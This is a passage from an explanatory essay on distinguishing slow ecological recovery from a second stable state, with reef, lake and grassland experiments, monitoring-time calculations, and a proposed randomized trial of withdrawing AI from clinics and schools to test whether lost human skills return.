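A record of an undisturbed system rarely shows whether it is returning slowly or has settled into a second stable state, but the two explanations predict different responses to an intervention. The table gives the predictions for five tests. Ghost attractors have their own column because a system near one will return by itself but may barely change for most of the time it takes to do so.

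| Test | Slow return to one equilibrium | Ghost | Second stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start matched units in both conditions | They converge steadily | They stay apart, then converge | They stay apart |
| Push the system slightly towards its old state | It keeps moving that way | It keeps moving that way | It falls back |
| Turn the driver back further | The delay changes little | The delay gets much shorter | Nothing happens until the driver passes the fold |
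| Slow the ramp | The loop closes | The loop keeps some width if the ramp crosses the folds | The loop keeps some width if the ramp crosses the folds |
| Reset a slow variable | The system returns quickly if that variable caused the delay | The delay shortens if that variable strengthens the feedback | The system returns only if that variable helps to keep it there |

### Starting from both states

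The most direct test is to start some units in the old condition and some in the new one, treat them all alike, and check whether they converge. Unusual weather affects both groups, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 ecological experiments that used this or a related test. Thirteen found alternative stable states, eight found none, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments did.

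None of those three was in the sea. Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues have since run a marine test at Moorea in French Polynesia, reported in *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs*. They started some reef plots with the tough brown seaweed *Turbinaria* and others with short turf algae, which young corals can colonise. They then varied how much fish could graze each plot, from not at all up to the natural level.

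On the outer reef, the starting condition mattered only at the second-lowest level of grazing. Under natural grazing, which was far higher, all the plots lost their seaweed. In the shallower lagoon, plots that started with turf had almost no seaweed under natural grazing, while plots that started with seaweed kept 5 to 12 per cent of the maximum amount. A test at a single level of the driver can therefore miss a second stable state that exists at other levels.

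### A single push

The lagoon results suggested two stable states, but the difference under natural grazing was small, so Schmitt and colleagues disturbed whole patch reefs that seaweed already dominated. On 15 reefs they removed the adult plants, as a large wave would. On 30 others they also removed the young plants, as a cyclone would. After 26 months, long enough for the seaweed population to have replaced itself at least five times, seaweed again dominated 13 of the 15 reefs where only adults had been removed, but only one of the 30 where young plants had been removed too. The reefs were still in the same states after 37 months.

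A system with one equilibrium would also take longer to return after a larger disturbance. To check for this, the researchers put small cages on half of the severely cleared reefs to keep fish out. Seaweed grew to maturity inside the cages within a year, so its spores were arriving and the surface was suitable. Outside the cages, fish kept it down, and they fed about five times as heavily on the cleared reefs as on the undisturbed ones. Three years can't rule out extremely slow regrowth, but this experiment documented the lack of recovery and also identified the feedback, which few field studies have done.

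A much smaller push can be informative if researchers watch which way the system moves afterwards. Suppose the lake equation describes two lakes, one with a phosphorus input of 0.40, where the murky state is stable, and one with an input of 0.38, where it is only a ghost. Managers remove enough algae to bring *x* down to 1.20 in both. Five time units later, *x* has risen to about 1.25 in the first lake and fallen to about 1.14 in the second. The test distinguishes the lakes even though their inputs are almost the same, but researchers would need several lakes of each kind to average out the noise.

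The push has to add whatever is missing. If a habitat contains only native plants, removing some of them shows only that they grow back, which they do whether or not the native-only state is a saddle. Adding a few invaders tests whether they can increase.

Researchers also need to keep monitoring after an apparent success. Each time managers removed plankton-eating fish from Lake Christina in Minnesota, the water stayed clear for up to ten years and then became murky again. Francis and colleagues cite long-term data suggesting that the murky state is now the only stable one.

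### Turning the driver back further

If a ghost is causing the delay, turning the driver back a little further should shorten it a lot. The next table gives the time the model lake takes to fall from 1.64 to 0.5. The last column is for a lake without recycling, whose rates are slowed about ninefold so that both lakes take equally long at 0.38.

| Phosphorus input | Lake with recycling | Slow lake with one equilibrium |
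|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Never | 23 |
| 0.38 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 17 |

The delays can also show where the fold is. Near a ghost, 1/*T*², where *T* is the delay, grows in proportion to the distance from the fold, so a straight line through its values at inputs of 0.38 and 0.37 reaches zero at the fold. This puts the fold at 0.389, which is correct to three decimal places. Managers would then know how far the input could rise before the murky state became stable again.

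Real delays may follow a different power law. Arroyo-Esquivel and colleagues fitted both the exponent and the scale to their simulated ghosts, which takes more data than fitting the scale alone. Each lake passes its ghost only once, so the test requires several similar lakes held at different inputs. With a single lake, managers can cut the input again during the delay and see whether the water starts to clear faster, though a change in the weather could have the same effect.

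### Slowing the ramp

Comparing ramps of different speeds can separate hysteresis from lag. Suppose a loop is 20 units wide and researchers repeat the experiment at an eighth of the speed. If the loop is all lag and the first ramp was slow enough for the lag to settle, the width falls to 2.5. If 15 units are hysteresis and 5 come from overshooting the folds, the width falls only to about 16 under the two-thirds law.

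This test is rarely practical outside a laboratory or a computer. The only conclusive example Schröder and colleagues found used baker's yeast. Matos, Flores and colleagues propose reducing the rain on grassland plots in steps until the grass collapses, then raising it again in steps (*Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands*, 2020). They estimate that perennial grassland could need 10 to 20 years to settle after each step. Their diagram has seven levels of rainfall, so the full experiment would last 70 to 140 years.

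Matos and colleagues suggest a faster test, which is to give plots different amounts of rain, withhold water until they have all collapsed, and then restore each plot's own amount. If only the wetter plots recover, the drier ones may have a second stable state. Every plot needs a source of seed, because otherwise the absence of a species could be mistaken for a second stable state.

### Measuring or resetting the slow variable

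A slow variable that is still changing is a reason to expect more recovery. If it has already returned to its old level but the rest of the system has not begun to recover, it is probably not what is preventing recovery.

Resetting the slow variable is a stronger test. In a deep lake, for example, managers can add alum to lock phosphorus in the mud. In the earlier phosphorus model, cutting the outside supply by 75 per cent left the water too rich in phosphorus for plants for 11 years. Also removing three quarters of the phosphorus in the mud made the water suitable within five months. If the plants still did not return, the cause would have to be something else, such as fish or a shortage of seed.

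The raking, sowing and carbon experiment at Cedar Creek applied the same idea to several possible causes at once. Testing every combination is useful because removing one obstacle may have no visible effect while another remains.

### How long to watch

A system with one equilibrium and a return rate of 0.02 a year closes 18 per cent of its gap to equilibrium in ten years. If a ten-year study measures this change with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the expected result is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. The study would therefore fail to detect the recovery more than half the time.

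To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the recovery, the expected change must be about 2.8 standard errors. If *s* is the standard error as a fraction of the original gap and *λ* is the return rate, the required time is

$$t = -\frac{\ln(1-2.8s)}{\lambda}$$

This gives the following times in years:

| Return rate per year | *s* = 5% | *s* = 10% | *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 8 |
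| 0.02 | 7.5 | 16 | 41 |
| 0.005 | 30 | 66 | 164 |

At a return rate of 0.02, halving the standard error (*s*) from 20 to 10 per cent shortens the required monitoring by 25 years, but it usually requires four times as many plots or people. If *s* is above about 36 per cent, even a complete recovery would be too small to detect reliably.

A study that finds no change can still put a limit on the return rate. If the estimated recovery after ten years is zero, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, a steady recovery with a half-life shorter than about 32 years is unlikely. This does not rule out a ghost attractor, because a system near one may close almost none of the gap until shortly before the transient ends. Detecting some recovery does not show that the rest will follow, because a system can recover partway and then settle in a second stable state.

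Ecologists often use a simpler rule, which Connell and Sousa proposed in 1983. A state counts as stable if it lasts for at least one complete turnover, meaning that every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. Schröder and colleagues apply it using the lifespan of the longest-lived species. The rule prevents researchers from mistaking a stand of old trees for a stable forest when no seedlings survive.

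But one turnover can be much too short when the pace of change depends on something other than how long individuals live. If the longest-lived plants live ten years and the return rate is 0.02, one turnover takes ten years, and a study of that length would probably miss the recovery. An annual plant that invaded as slowly as the one in the earlier crawl-by example would go unnoticed for almost 14 turnovers. Perennial grasses live up to about 20 years, so Cedar Creek's heavily fertilized plots would have passed the test just before they apparently began to recover. Some of the 13 positive results in the review could be long transients for the same reason, though many of those experiments lasted several turnovers.

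Regular changes in the environment can also set the minimum observation time. Mushet, McKenna and McLean (2019), in *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems*, discuss wetlands on the North American prairie that fill and dry out in climate cycles that can last decades. Seeds and eggs of wet-phase species survive in the ground through the dry phase, so the next wet period will bring the old community back, even though the dry wetland may look permanently changed after several generations of plants. Mushet and colleagues recommend judging stability over at least one full cycle.

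### Managing without knowing

In the invader simulation by Francis and colleagues, sowing native plants was the worst remedy, but managers who mistook the saddle for a stable state could not see this. Managers acted whenever the invader's density rose above 0.02, but at most once a year, and they had to act much more often when they only sowed natives than under the other strategies. The crawl-by formula explains why. If the invader grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, removing nine tenths of it delays its takeover by 4.6 years, while sowing natives in a habitat they already fill removes no invaders.

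A fitted model with a saddle correctly ranked sowing last, although it could understate how much worse sowing was. Standard statistical methods for time series also tended to misidentify the saddle. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the precision of the fit.

In the lake simulation, managers checked the lake every five years, and each further cut they made lowered the phosphorus input by either 0.01 or 0.1. If one time unit in the lake equation is a year, a lake with an input of 0.38 clears in about 22 years without further cuts. Two small cuts shorten this to about 15 years, and a single large cut at year five shortens it to about nine. The large cut clears the lake about six years sooner than the two small ones, but it reduces the input five times as much as they do together. Although a lake at 0.38 eventually clears without any of these cuts, one at 0.40 stays murky unless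 managers cut the input further.

Waiting can work only if the state is transient or chance ends it. Suppose planners care about the next 50 years, a transient would end in 20, and they think a transient and a stable state are equally likely. Waiting would then mean 35 years of murky water on average. An intervention that works immediately is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm those 35 years would cause.

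Knowing whether the system is in a long transient or a second stable state would not always change the decision. If the intervention costs less than 20 years of harm, planners should intervene in either case, and if it costs more than 50, they should wait in either case. The diagnosis matters only between those limits. If the transient would end in 2 years instead of 20, the range widens to 2 to 50 years, so a diagnosis is most valuable when the wait would be short.

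A desirable state can pose the same problem. *Transients in ecology* (Abbott, Cuddington and Hastings, 2021) describes the case that Boettiger studied, where such a state is either stable but vulnerable to chance or certain to end. In *Conservation decision-making under long transients* (2019), Boettiger simulated a manager who wrongly believed that a ghost was a stable state and discovered the mistake late. A manager with more open beliefs learned less but acted more cautiously, and Boettiger concluded that precaution is sometimes better than knowledge.

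### When a delay is as bad as permanence

Matos and colleagues agree with Isbell and colleagues that managers do not always need to distinguish slow recovery from no recovery, and say the distinction is sometimes "impractical or unnecessary". Schröder and colleagues consider it more important, arguing that the effects of history in a transient are reversible and temporary, even if they last a long time.

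The cost of a temporary loss relative to a permanent one depends partly on how heavily people discount the future. At a discount rate *r*, the present cost of a loss that lasts *D* years is 1 − e^(−*rD*) times that of a permanent loss. At 5 per cent a year, a 20-year loss is 63 per cent as costly as a permanent one, and a 50-year loss is 92 per cent as costly. At 2 per cent, the figures are 33 and 63 per cent.

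It is reasonable to treat a change that takes several decades to reverse as nearly irreversible when deciding how hard to try to prevent it, but it is a mistake to do so when choosing how to repair the damage. Every small improvement brings a slowly returning system closer to its old state, but small improvements disappear if the system is in a second stable state, as they did on 13 of the 15 moderately cleared reefs. In that case, the same money is better spent on one large intervention.

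### Designing a trial that withdraws AI

Most studies of people who lost access to AI were too short to test recovery, and some lacked a comparison group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises two further doubts about the Polish colonoscopy study. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths, and it found no significant fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy.

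A longer study can't by itself separate a slow return from a second stable state. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After adopting AI, students scored higher on homework and lower on closed-book exams, with longer-run losses on entrance exams. But the students were not made to stop using AI, so these results don't show whether the losses would last if they stopped.

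A better design would randomize when each workplace or school gives up AI. For example, of 60 similar clinics that already use it, 20 could stop at once, 20 could stop three years later, and 20 could continue. All of them would test their staff without AI every six months. The clinics still using AI would show what would have happened without stopping, and comparing the two groups that stopped would show whether three more years of use made recovery slower. Scores from before AI, where they exist, would show how far there was to recover.

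To test for two stable states, researchers could retrain all the staff at a random half of the clinics that stop, then give every clinic the same work. The retrained and untrained clinics should converge if there is one equilibrium and stay apart if both levels are stable. Retraining whole clinics is better than retraining individuals because colleagues teach one another. The number of clinics also matters more than the number of staff, because the comparison is between clinics.

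Two years of normal practice would separate the two invented models of a profession, which ten years of AI use could not do. In both models, average skill was 59 per cent when normal practice resumed. Two years later, it had risen to 64 in the model with one equilibrium and fallen to 57 in the model with two stable states. If a different 100 people are tested each time and the spread of scores is the same as before, the difference between these changes is about three standard errors.

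That timetable depends on the invented rates, and a shortage of teachers could make the real one much longer. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes reinstating the practice that AI displaced as a remedy for lost medical skills that is straightforward in principle. But somebody has to supervise that practice, so a trial should record training capacity as a slow variable, including the number of qualified teachers, the number of beginners hired, the hours of supervised work without AI and the time beginners take to qualify.

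If training capacity is growing again while average skill remains low, a slow return is likely. If capacity is back to normal and skill is still falling, something else must be causing the decline. Researchers could also lend experienced teachers to a random half of the clinics that stop using AI. Faster recovery there would show that a shortage of teachers was causing the delay, much as sowing at Cedar Creek showed that a shortage of seed was part of the problem. Researchers would eventually have to withdraw the visiting teachers to find out whether the recovery could sustain itself.

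Researchers could use the same design in schools by introducing an AI ban in random order and reteaching missed material in half of the schools. They would also have to measure how much students use AI at home. In hospitals, an ethics board might reasonably refuse a long withdrawal if the AI was helping patients. A lasting loss is most likely in the places most dependent on AI, but those places would probably be the least willing to take part.

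### Changes that no trial can reach

A withdrawal trial works only if some units can change while others remain comparable. There is only one world economy, so we can't compare one where companies and governments give up AI with one where they keep it. Countries can't serve as replicates because they differ too much and influence one another too strongly. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen at this global scale. So would a narrowing of the beliefs that circulate between people and language models, since people in a school without AI still read what models write for everyone else.

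Small trials are also likely to make recovery look too easy, because participants can still hire experts who trained elsewhere and may be compensated for lost business. Researchers could test retraining, teaching and recruitment separately and combine the results in a model, but they would have to add the competition and politics that the trials left out.

To find the level below which a profession could not rebuild itself, researchers would have to reduce it below that level. They could do this with a simulated profession or perhaps with a minor craft, but it would be too dangerous to try with a country's surgeons or elections.
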